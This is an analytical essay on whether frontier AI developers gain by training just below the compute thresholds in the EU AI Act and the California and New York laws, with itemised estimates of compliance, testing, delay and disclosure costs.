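# Do frontier AI developers have real incentives to train just under compute thresholds?

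## What compute thresholds are and what a model just under one escapes

A compute threshold is an amount of computation, set in law, above which the developer of an artificial intelligence (AI) model takes on extra duties. Thresholds apply to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. This is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single arithmetic operation on two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. The European Union's AI Act sets its main threshold at 10^25 FLOP, or ten trillion trillion operations. California and New York set theirs at 10^26, as did President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked.

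Under these laws, a developer that wants to use 1.5 × 10^25 operations can lawfully choose to stop at 9 × 10^24 and avoid most of the duties that apply above the threshold. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how burdensome those duties are and how much worse the smaller model is.

Training compute is a total and has to be kept apart from the speed of the machines. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip common in AI data centres, which performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations if it runs at its rated speed for a week. At that rate a developer would need some 53,000 such chips for a week to reach 10^25. Real runs are slower, and the worked examples in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) assume that chips manage half their rated speed, which doubles the number.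 The guidelines also offer a shortcut for large language models of the standard design:

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of parameters) × (number of training tokens)

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 floating-point operations.

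Legislators like training compute as a measure mainly because it is available early. Heim and Koessler point out that a developer can estimate it before the run starts, that the calculation takes little effort, and that an outsider such as a cloud provider can check it. Compute also rises with the cost of training, so a high enough threshold doesn't affect small firms. It also roughly tracks ability, since patterns known as scaling laws link more training compute to lower prediction error, which tends to come with better performance. Heim and Koessler conclude that a threshold should serve as an initial filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look, and that tests of the model itself should decide what happens next. Recital 111 of the AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also refers to an initial threshold that should be adjusted as technology changes.

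Heim and Koessler argue that compute is hard to get around because a developer who uses less of it generally ends up with a less capable and therefore less risky model. If so, a developer who stops just under a threshold gives up some capability in exchange for the exemption, and the public loses little protection. The argument holds for a given architecture and training method, but methods improve, and Heim and Koessler accept that a fixed amount of compute yields more capability each year. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, goes further and denies that training compute determines capability at the frontier, since developers now get a good deal of performance from computation done while the model is answering. That is a fair objection to using compute as a measure of danger, but it matters less to a developer comparing two runs planned at the same time with the same methods, because the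 larger run should still give the better model.

### The thresholds and their duties

| Law and line | Trigger | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, 10^23 FLOP (a guide) | The model | Technical documentation; information for firms that build on the model; copyright policy; public summary of training content | August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, above 10^25 FLOP | The model | The duties above, plus notice to the Commission, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reports and cybersecurity | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
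| California SB 53, above 10^26 | The company, once it trains or starts to train such a model | Transparency report for each new model above the line; incident reports within 15 days | January 2026 |
| California SB 53, above 10^26 and over $500 million in yearly revenue | The company | The duties above, plus a published safety framework and summaries of risk assessments | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, above 10^26 | The company, as in California | Transparency report for each new model above the line; incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
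| New York RAISE Act, above 10^26 and $500 million in yearly revenue | The company | The duties above, plus a published framework, quarterly risk summaries, a filed disclosure statement and a share of the regulator's costs | 1 January 2027 |

Illinois's SB 315 brings annual audits from 2028.

The EU figures did not change when the Act was recently amended. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems but, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq (2026), neither suspends nor defers the duties on general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Article 51* page, which shows the text as consolidated on 27 July 2026, still has 10^25. The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), these include evaluating a model,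 restricting access to it and fining its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The 10^23 threshold is looser than the 10^25 one. The Act regulates "general-purpose" models, those able to do a wide range of distinct tasks, but does not set a numerical threshold for them. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model probably qualifies if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A system that only transcribes speech does not qualify even at 10^24 FLOP, while a very versatile model below 10^23 can. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

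Above 10^25, the Act presumes that a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore classes it as a general-purpose model with systemic risk. *Article 55*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, places additional duties on the developers of these models. It requires them to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); assess and mitigate systemic risks; report serious incidents; and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. These duties apply to each model separately, so a company with one model above the threshold and four below it has them only for the one above it.

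The American state laws work differently. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained such a model or begun to. It defines a large frontier developer as one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers. New York amended its act in March 2026 to follow California closely, but with a shorter deadline for incident reports and rule-making power for the state's Department of Financial Services, as the law firm DWT explains in *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

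The disclosure required of every frontier developer is light. California's transparency report covers things like the release date, supported languages and intended uses, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). A large developer must also include its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. California's penalties reach $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An analysis by the California State Assembly shows that the figure was $10 million in an earlier draft of the bill. New York can impose $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

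Staying below the threshold benefits some firms much more than others, because the state laws classify companies by what they have already done. A large company that has never gone above 10^26 stays outside SB 53's frontier duties by remaining below it. If the same company had crossed the line last year, holding its next model to 9 × 10^25 would avoid the transparency report for that model, but the company would still be a large frontier developer, with a framework to maintain and, in New York, quarterly summaries to file. Nearly all the benefit comes from never crossing. A young firm with $100 million in revenue has little to avoid in either state, because above the line it would owe only the light duties. In the EU, a provider faces the decision again with every new model, although the Commission's guidelines let it develop some risk mitigations once and apply them to all its models, so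 the second crossing should take less work than the first.

The state thresholds may also be less durable than the European one. DWT notes that a presidential executive order directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws, and that California's and New York's would be prime targets.

### What stopping short does not escape

A language model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP is at ninety times the European Commission's 10^23 guide for general-purpose models. The Commission's *Article 53* page lists the duties of every provider of such a model: technical documentation for regulators, information for firms that build products on the model, a policy for complying with copyright law, and a public summary of the training content. A provider outside the EU must normally also appoint a representative inside it. Open-source models below the systemic-risk class are exempt from some of these duties.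 Otherwise, staying under 10^25 removes none of them, so they don't belong in an estimate of what a developer saves.

A model under the threshold can still face the systemic-risk duties, because the threshold only creates a presumption and the underlying test is capability. Under Article 51, the Commission may place a smaller model in the class if it finds that the model's abilities or effects match those of the leading models. It can do this on its own initiative or after its scientific panel sends it a formal alert. The criteria in Annex XIII to the Act, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, the kinds of input and output, and compute, which may be indicated by the estimated cost, duration or energy consumption of training. The duties begin when the Commission informs the provider of its decision. The provider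 must wait six months before asking for a reassessment, and the request must rest on new reasons that have arisen since the decision, according to the European Commission's *Article 52* page.

How much this power should worry a developer depends on how capable its model is. Most developers who stop below the threshold give up capability, and a model clearly behind the leaders is unlikely to be designated. The risk is greater for a developer whose unusually efficient methods get it close to the frontier with less than 10^25 FLOP. It loses little by stopping there, but designation could impose the obligations it avoided. Until it is designated, though, it doesn't have to notify the Commission. The Commission can add benchmarks to the Act's criteria, and its guidelines state that, until it does, a provider developing its own model has to notify only when compute passes the threshold.

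Article 51 also instructs the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. Heim and Koessler see reason to lower it as better algorithms make smaller runs more capable, and to raise it if the models it covers are found to pose limited risk. A developer who designs a run to fit under 10^25 is relying on the threshold not being lowered while the model is on sale.

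A provider whose model crosses the threshold can argue, when it notifies the Commission, that the model exceptionally presents no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the provider carries the burden of proof and must show with actual or forecast benchmark results that the model falls short of the most advanced ones. Existing or planned safeguards do not count as a reason. The duties continue while the Commission considers the case and end only if it accepts the argument.

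Still, the test compares a model with the frontier, which keeps moving further above the threshold. When Heim and Koessler wrote, the compute behind the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that pace, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP would soon produce only a mid-range model, and its developer might do better to exceed the threshold and contest the classification than to cut the run in half. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so the argument is easiest for developers only slightly over it, who also have the most reason to consider stopping short.

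### Stopping short, restructuring and misreporting

People discussing compute thresholds often confuse three things a developer might do to avoid them. A developer that stops short trains with less compute than it wanted and accepts a weaker model. One that restructures tries to keep the capability while lowering the count, either by moving work into forms the rules leave out or by using more compute after training. One that misreports trains the model it wanted and gives the regulator a false figure. The calculation that follows applies only to stopping short, the subject here, because the other two don't involve deliberately sacrificing capability.

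The Commission's rules generally require providers to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) and the generation of private synthetic data. A developer that generates 100 artificial samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100. Compute behind any existing models that it merges into the new one counts too, and so does later training that another firm performs on its behalf. Providers don't have to count failed experiments or the training of a larger "parent" model whose outputs then teach a smaller one, a technique called distillation. A company may distil a small model because small models are cheap to run, which is ordinary engineering, or to keep a frontier model off the list, which is restructuring, and the two look alike from outside.

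Staying under a threshold takes planning. Under the guidelines, a provider should estimate its compute before the main run begins and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate is over the threshold. The estimate can be off by up to 30%, so a developer who honestly reports 8 × 10^24 may have used 1.04 × 10^25. To be safe, it would have to aim for about 7.7 × 10^24. It also has to leave room for any further training it does on the same model after release, which adds to the total. Heim and Koessler put fine-tuning at around 1% of the main run in most cases, and at 14% in the largest case they knew of apart from one small robotics model. Intent also matters under the state laws. DWT advises companies to ask whether their training exceeds or "is intended to exceed" 10^26, which suggests that a firm that plans to cross the threshold but stops halfway may already be a frontier developer.

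### The question as a comparison

Call the amount of compute a developer would choose if there were no threshold its preferred run, and a run that uses exactly the permitted amount the threshold run. If the preferred run is below the line anyway, nothing is at stake. If it is above, the developer gains by stopping short when

(value of the preferred run) − (value of the threshold run) < crossing cost

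Value here means expected profit after training costs, so it already includes the money saved on a smaller run. Crossing cost is everything the developer pays or loses only because the model is over the threshold. It excludes safety tests the company would run anyway, the Article 53 duties, and obligations that a past run has already triggered. It should also be discounted for the chance that the Commission designates the smaller model regardless, and for the chance that it would have released the larger one from the systemic-risk class.

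The left-hand side depends mainly on how far the developer's preferred run is above the threshold. A developer whose preferred run is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP gives up about a tenth of its compute to get under the EU line. Because the preferred run is the most profitable size, a slightly smaller run loses very little profit, and even a modest crossing cost could outweigh that loss. A developer who wants 10^26 would have to give up nine tenths. At some size between these two, crossing and stopping short are equally profitable, and the ratio of that size to the threshold is the break-even ratio. A ratio of 1.2 would mean that thresholds influence only the few developers who would otherwise land just above them, while a ratio of 5 would mean that they shape the plans of a large part of the industry.

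## Estimating the staff, testing and paperwork costs of crossing

The break-even ratio can be large only if crossing is expensive, and supporters of compute thresholds tend to think it is cheap. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which answers critics of thresholds, relies on the link between compute and money, because a threshold requires testing only from developers who can afford it. Alex Bores, the New York Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, describes its targets in *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom* as companies spending over $100 million to train the most capable models. A few salaries and some reports would seem to add little to a budget that size.

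That argument holds for the largest companies, but it is much weaker for a developer whose training run would slightly exceed 10^25 FLOP, because the computing time for a run of that size costs far less than $100 million.

### An itemised estimate for the EU

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* estimates the cost of each compliance task, counting only the work that the law would add to what companies were already doing. The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy, published it in December 2023, while the EU's institutions were still negotiating the Act, and used it to argue for stricter rules on large models.

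The largest cost is internal evaluation, meaning tests by the developer's own staff. For a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, The Future Society assumes five extra people for three months. Three are operations and legal staff, each paid €200,000 a year, and two are red teamers, who look for ways to make the model misbehave, each paid €424,906 a year. Together they cost about €362,500. The Future Society also assumes the work takes a third longer for each tenfold increase in compute, which gives four months and €483,000 at 10^25 FLOP.

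External evaluation is cheaper. The Future Society assumes that an outside expert charges $3,000 a day and works ten days in a one-month evaluation, that the developer assigns one and a half staff to help, and that the evaluating firm adds a flat €30,000. One evaluation then costs about €92,000. It also assumes that half of the models at 10^25 fail the first time and need a second evaluation, so the expected cost is one and a half evaluations, or €138,000. At 10^26, it assumes that each evaluation takes three months and that nine in ten models fail once, which raises the expected cost to €410,000.

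The remaining €360,000 pays for technical documentation and a quality management system, meaning written procedures for making sure a company follows its own rules. The Future Society took these figures from the Commission's 2021 impact assessment, which estimated about €330,000 for a quality management system and €20,000 to €30,000 for documenting one high-risk AI system. The Future Society assumes the same total for models of every size.

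| Item | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | €362,500 | €483,000 | €644,000 |
| External evaluation | €101,000 | €138,000 | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €981,000 | €1,414,000 |
| Investment needed to build the model | €61 million | €234 million | €1,993 million |
| Compliance as a share of investment | 1.34% | 0.42% | 0.07% |

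(The first column works out at 1.36%; the reported total differs because The Future Society rounded each item before adding them up.) The share falls steeply because compliance costs rise by about 70% from the smallest model to the largest, while the investment rises about 33-fold.

The Future Society estimated the cost of complying with Article 28b of the European Parliament's June 2023 text, which never became law in that form. Article 28b would have applied to every foundation model (the term then used for general-purpose models), whatever its training compute. Because the final Act requires documentation from every provider, up to €30,000 of the estimated total covers work a developer must do whether its model is above or below 10^25 FLOP.

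The larger problem is that The Future Society's estimate omits incident reports and cybersecurity, both of which the final Act requires above 10^25. Good security could cost more than everything in the table, although a company with a valuable model would buy much of it anyway to keep competitors from stealing its work. The estimate's ten days of outside expertise also seem too few today. Under the guidance that the Commission later published for these models, a developer has to examine at least four separate kinds of risk, which would leave at most two and a half days for each.

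The Future Society cautiously used San Francisco salaries, which it says are usually two to three times European ones, and assumed that many models would fail their first evaluation. It calls the result an upper bound, but that can only be true of the tasks it counted. For those tasks, about €1 million is a reasonable figure for a first model at 10^25.

### How much the training budget matters

The 0.42% depends at least as much on the €234 million investment estimate as on the €1 million. The Future Society started from GPT-4, the OpenAI model released in 2023, and estimated that training it took 25,000 A100 chips at about $12,500 each. It added networking and other hardware, energy and half of OpenAI's 2022 staff costs, then scaled the hardware and energy costs down in proportion to compute. This method counts the full purchase price of the cluster against a single model, which assumes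 the chips have no value after training.

The Future Society did this because in 2023 cloud companies often didn't have enough chips in one place for the largest runs, so a developer had to buy its own, and raising the capital was the hard part. But after the run ends, the cluster can train the next model or serve customers. If a developer already owns the hardware or can rent it, the choice between 9 × 10^24 and 1.5 × 10^25 operations is a choice about how to use some weeks of machine time.

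Rental prices are a better guide to what those weeks are worth. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the compute costs about $7 million for a 10^25 run and about $70 million for a 10^26 run. They assumed a price of $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic, for an H100, the Nvidia chip that followed the A100. Their estimates cover only the main training run and leave out salaries and later fine-tuning.

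H100 rents are now higher. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the mid-October hourly price at $2.74 in an index of transactions at specialist AI cloud firms and at $3.53 as the median of 36 advertised offers. At those rates, the compute that Heim and Koessler priced at $7 million would cost between $10.7 million and $13.7 million, and a 10^26 run between $107 million and $137 million.

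The difference arises partly because the original figure was optimistic and partly because the market has tightened this year. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, which introduced an index of one-year H100 contracts in the spring, reported a 40% rise in their price. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites an estimate from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz that H100 rents have risen 35% since January. Heim and Koessler had pointed to the opposite long-run trend, in which the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. A developer using newer chips may still pay less per operation than these figures suggest, though rents for Nvidia's newer B200 have risen 120%.

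The table below compares The Future Society's figure of €981,000 (about $1.06 million at the exchange rate it used) with four versions of the budget for a 10^25 run.

| What counts as the budget | Budget | Compliance as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Purchased cluster, energy and a year's staff, from The Future Society | $253 million | 0.42% |
| Compute rented at $2.74 an hour, plus the same staff | $55 million | 1.9% |
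| Compute rented at $2.74 an hour | $10.7 million | 9.9% |
| Compute rented at $1.80 an hour, from Heim and Koessler | $7 million | 15% |

The second row is probably closest to the full cost of developing a model, but its staff bill of about $45 million comes from OpenAI, and a small laboratory would spend much less on staff. The European Commission's question-and-answer document *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimates that a training run at the threshold costs tens of millions of euros, which is between the second row and the third.

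The choice of comparison matters most if The Future Society badly underestimated the costs. If every item were ten times as expensive, the total would still be only about 4% of its investment figure, and anyone using that figure would still call compliance negligible. But the total would also be roughly equal to the cost of renting compute for the entire run.

So "nine-figure budget" describes the companies at the frontier and a run at the American threshold, since 10^26 operations now cost over $100 million to rent, but not a run at the European threshold of 10^25. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* (2026), a page from a research group that tracks AI spending, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, or around $110 million a day. At that rate, it spends the rental cost of a 10^25 run every two or three hours. Whether compliance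 costs $1 million or $10 million can hardly influence how Anthropic sizes a model, but it could determine the size of the first large model built by a company raising $30 million to do so.

### Staff needed for the EU Code of Practice

The Act contains little detail on how a provider should evaluate a model or mitigate its risks. The Commission supplied more in July 2025 in a Code of Practice, which providers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply. Nobody appears to have published a cost estimate for the final version. The closest is in *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, where Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, thought that a company already taking reasonable steps against major risks would need at most one more programme manager, one more lawyer and one more engineer to meet the provisions on systemic risk.

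Brundage said the number might be somewhat higher than three, though certainly not several dozen, and he hadn't consulted a lawyer. If the first two each earn The Future Society's figure of €200,000 and the engineer earns its figure for a red teamer, the three cost about €825,000 a year. This is close to The Future Society's total, but that total covers a burst of work around the release of one model, whereas Brundage's three people stay on the payroll. Two years of their work would cost about €1.65 million, though they could cover several models.

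One provision in the draft would have made this estimate much too low. Measure 10.4 set a target for the engineering hours spent drawing out a model's dangerous capabilities during tests. For the highest risk tiers, those hours had to average 75% of the hours spent on the company's largest project outside safety. Brundage pointed out that this project may be the next frontier model itself, with dozens or hundreds of people on it, so a company would have to nearly double its engineering staff or cut back its other work. For a project with 100 engineers, the target implies 75 people, or about €32 million a year at the red teamer's salary, which is more than all the ordinary paperwork would cost. Brundage recommended scrapping the target. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025) describes no such quota in its analysis of the final safety chapter.

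CSET gives a less reassuring picture of the final Code than Brundage did of the draft. It judged that the safety chapter goes "far beyond current industry practices". A provider must always assess four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of control over the model
- offensive cyber capabilities
- harmful manipulation of people

A developer that crosses the threshold has to decide in advance what level of risk it will accept, test the model against that level, and keep mitigating and retesting until every risk is acceptable. After release, it has to continue with lighter evaluations, monitoring and incident tracking. A significant update to the model can require a new assessment. CSET cites a review in which fewer than half of the firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

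These two accounts are compatible, because Brundage's estimate applies only to companies that already have a serious safety programme, and CSET's evidence is that many lacked one in 2025. A developer starting from little would have to build one. If that took ten people at the average pay of the three in Brundage's estimate, it would cost about €2.7 million a year, or between a fifth and a little over a quarter of the rent for a 10^25 run. The figure of ten is only an illustration, and nobody has counted the staff such a company would need.

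### Hours of work under the American state laws

The only published figures for the state laws seem to be estimates of working time. In *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025), who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, estimated that complying with the RAISE Act would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 in each later year. He was arguing against the bill, which New York's legislature had not yet passed. He got the numbers by asking several leading language models to read it and estimate the hours a frontier company would need.

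The upper end of the estimated hours is about one and a half full-time jobs. Rinehart's earlier article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), lists official hourly wages, from $25.91 for office support staff to $100.61 for lawyers, and a market rate of $395 for a contract software engineer. At the lawyer's rate, the first year would cost between $108,000 and $283,000. At the engineer's rate, the highest estimate comes to $1.1 million, about 1% of the cost of renting compute for a 10^26 run, the threshold at which the law applies. Rinehart disliked the bill and The Future Society wanted tougher rules, yet neither gives a figure much above $1 million for the first year.

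The agreement is weak evidence that Rinehart's method is reliable. In an earlier article, he tried it on a reporting rule that the US Commerce Department had proposed for developers of advanced models, and the results varied fourfold. ChatGPT estimated 280 hours for a company's first year, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. The department had estimated 5,000 hours a year in total, or 333 hours each if the rule covers 15 companies, and industry groups told it that this was too low. Official estimates of this kind are also unreliable. When the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed 200 of them, it found one too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours. Rinehart himself calls his figures heroic and presents them as a gut check.

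*New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis*, a published Claude output, may be one of the estimates Rinehart used, since its upper figure for later years, 1,600 hours, matches the top of his range for those years. It gives a first-year total of 2,100 to 2,800 hours, but its items add up to 1,900 to 2,600. For later years it gives 1,200 to 1,600 hours, but the items add up to 800 to 1,115. It gives no evidence for any item. Errors like these don't change the order of magnitude, but they are a good reason not to rely on the difference between 1,070 hours and 2,810.

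Both estimates also describe a stricter bill than the one that became law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that New York's final act requires no independent audit and has no whistleblower provisions. Those two duties account for 500 to 650 hours in the Claude output, about a quarter of the first-year total and a third of the total in later years. But the final act also has costs that the output does not include. Under New York State's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, large frontier developers share the whole cost of administering the law and must renew their disclosure statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. Few companies are large frontier developers, so each one's share could be noticeable, but it depends on a budget that the new oversight office has not yet set.

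There is no comparable estimate for California's SB 53. Complying with it should cost less than complying with its predecessor, SB 1047, would have. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, and according to the law firm ZwillGen, the legislature then dropped several of its requirements, including annual audits, safety procedures before training and the ability to shut a model down completely. SB 53 also overlaps heavily with New York's RAISE Act. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) describes their scope as identical apart from a few qualifiers in the RAISE Act, such as a link to the state and an exemption for academic research. A company that has prepared for one has therefore done most of the work for the other, and adding separate estimates for the two would count much of that work twice.

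Illinois adds a larger cost. From 2028, a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year to check its compliance and internal controls, as Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains. The auditor must have technical expertise in frontier model safety, and Davis Wright Tremaine adds that the law has detailed rules on conflicts of interest and on publishing the report. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, the developer must also give the auditor all the materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. Staff have to find and explain these materials. Developers would also pay regulatory fees and file a disclosure statement every year, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, written before the governor signed the bill.

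Nobody seems to have estimated what these audits cost, but the figures above allow a rough guess. The Claude output allots 300 to 400 staff hours to a first audit of a similar kind, which would cost $30,000 to $40,000 at the lawyer's hourly rate and up to $158,000 at the engineer's. If the auditor works for 30 days at The Future Society's rate of $3,000 a day, that adds $90,000. The total is at most about $250,000 a year, and only companies with over $500 million in revenue have to pay it. Auditors with the right expertise are scarce and may charge several times as much, but the cost would still be small relative to that revenue.

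### The cost of one more model

All these figures are for a company starting from nothing, or at least complying for the first time. The cost of crossing a threshold is the marginal cost, the extra that one particular model adds, which can be very different from these figures.

The gap between the paperwork for a first crossing and for later ones is widest under the state laws. DLA Piper (2025) explains that California requires a large developer to review its safety framework at least once a year, and to publish any material change within 30 days along with its reasons. That work doesn't grow with the number of models the company trains, and each additional model mainly adds a transparency report. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* explains that New York accepts the report's contents inside a system card, the document many developers already publish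 with a new model to describe its abilities and tests. The Illinois audit also covers the company, so it is required every year whether or not there is a new model. For a company that crossed 10^26 last year and already publishes system cards, the extra paperwork for the next model may be a few days' work.

In the EU, more of the cost recurs with each model. CSET describes one safety framework for the company and a separate report for each model, which must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable. The Future Society estimates that a second model at 10^25 would need no new quality management system and no extra documentation, since it has to be documented anyway. The remaining cost would be the two evaluations, at about €620,000. Some of this work repeats what a careful developer already does. Brundage noted that existing system cards cover a large fraction of the topics in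 the draft Code, and he worried that companies would have to rewrite the same material in slightly different forms for the Commission. If the Commission accepts the existing tests and documents, the extra cost could be far below €620,000.

It is harder to say whether the legal duties add costs for a company that already does its own testing. In *NY sends AI frontier model bill to the governor's desk*, an article from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Bores says his bill largely copies voluntary commitments that large technology companies made under President Biden and at the 2024 AI summit in Seoul. If the companies would have kept those commitments anyway, the law costs them little beyond the paperwork. But Bores also argues that they need a law because competition pushes them to test less. In his example, one company spends six months on safety testing, a rival spends three and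 launches first, and the first company then cuts its testing to three months and later to less.

If a company would have run the tests anyway, they add nothing to its cost of crossing the threshold. If it would instead have cut them to keep up with a rival, the law adds the cost of that testing, and the largest part may be the time lost before launch.

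## Estimating the costs of delay, disclosure and liability

A developer with large sales can lose far more from a late launch than from paperwork. If a company earns $1 billion a week and expects its next model to add 5%, or $50 million a week, a legal duty that delays the launch by four weeks would cost it $200 million in sales. The direct costs of crossing the EU threshold for the first time, about $1 million, equal the sales lost in about three and a half hours of delay. Renting the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run costs less than the sales lost in two days.

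People who call the duties trivial usually count only salaries. A developer deciding whether to cross a compute threshold will also worry about documents that rivals and plaintiffs can read, a regulator who wants to inspect the model, and fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Any of these could exceed the direct costs, but the calculation should include only the part that results from crossing the threshold.

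### How much a delay costs

The $200 million needs adjusting in both directions. It measures lost sales, and a company that sells less also spends less on running the model. If running the model takes half of each extra dollar of sales, a four-week delay costs $100 million in profit. But customers who sign up with a rival during the delay may not come back, and a company that has the same delay with three models a year loses that money three times.

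A delay costs a small company less in lost sales. If the company sells $100 million a year and a new model would raise that by 5%, the gain is worth about $96,000 a week, so a four-week delay costs about $385,000, which is less than the paperwork costs. But if the new model is the company's first strong product and would double its sales, the same delay costs $7.7 million, more than half the cost of renting the compute for a 10^25 FLOP training run.

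Training just under the threshold avoids the delay but leaves the company with a weaker product. If the smaller model added 4% to sales instead of 5%, the company in the first example would lose $10 million a week while it sold that model. After twenty weeks, the loss would equal the cost of the delay. Avoiding a single delay therefore justifies a smaller run only if the delay is long or the gap in capability is small.

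### Whether the laws hold up a launch

No developer needs a regulator's approval to release a model under the EU, California or New York laws. In the EU, the provider notifies the Commission and then generally arranges the evaluations itself. Slaughter and May's legal briefing *The EU AI Act* (2026) contrasts this with proposals for outside bodies to test models before release. In California and New York, a developer must publish its transparency report by the time it releases the model, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It can write most of that report during training.

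New York comes closest to requiring a licence. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a current disclosure statement and paying a fee. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, not the safety of a model, and the company can file it long before a launch.

Under The Future Society's assumptions about outside evaluations and repeat tests, testing takes an average of 1.5 months for a 10^25 FLOP model and 5.7 months for a 10^26 FLOP model. If none of this testing overlapped with other work, the developer in the example would lose about $325 million on the smaller model and $1.2 billion on the larger.

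In practice, developers can do much of the testing during training, using the working copies of the model they save, which leaves less to check in the final version. Extra staff can also shorten the work. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

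The law causes only the part of a delay that the developer would not have accepted anyway. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, seven months after finishing its training, and that period included safety testing even though none of these laws applied then. A law that in effect requires eight weeks of testing adds no delay for a developer that already tests for ten, but it adds four weeks for one that would have tested for four. If Bores is right that competition pushes companies to test less and less, the legal duties will cause more delay over time. Developers don't seem to publish how long their own policies have held up each launch, so the delay caused by the law is hard to estimate.

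If a model fails its tests, however, the mitigation and retesting that the EU's Code of Practice requires could take months. A company with a similar policy of its own would also hold the model back, if it followed the policy. For a developer with a serious safety programme, a four-week delay caused purely by the law is probably unusual. Even so, a one-in-ten chance of such a delay would cost the company in the example $20 million on average, about twenty times the direct costs.

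The company could reduce its losses by launching elsewhere first. The EU's duties for general-purpose models apply to models on the EU market, so if a fifth of the extra sales come from Europe, delaying only the European launch by four weeks costs $40 million. Slaughter and May thinks some providers may delay features or whole products in Europe because of a different rule, which covers foreign AI systems whose output people use in the EU. That rule applies regardless of training compute, so crossing 10^25 would not cause those delays.

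The suspension of Fable 5 in June 2026 did not involve a compute threshold, so it is an imperfect guide to what crossing one would cost a developer. Anthropic released the model on 9 June. On 12 June the US government put export controls on it and on Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

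Anthropic gives no figure for lost sales, so the episode doesn't help estimate the cost. A developer also couldn't have avoided it by training under a compute threshold, because the government was responding to a report about the model's behaviour. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities.

### Disclosure, security and access to the model

The other indirect costs depend much more on which law creates them.

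| Cost | Source | Does crossing the threshold cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Launch delay | EU evaluation and mitigation duties | Only the time beyond the developer's own testing |
| Limits on deployment | The Commission's power to restrict, withdraw or recall models | Partly; the power also covers smaller general-purpose models |
| Published safety framework | California and New York | Yes, on a large company's first crossing |
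| Incident reports | EU, California and New York | Yes |
| Security | EU; the state laws require a description of security practices | Only the spending beyond what the company would choose |
| Regulators' access | EU | Partly; crossing adds questions and duties to check |
| Fines | All three | Yes in the states; in the EU, crossing adds duties to break |

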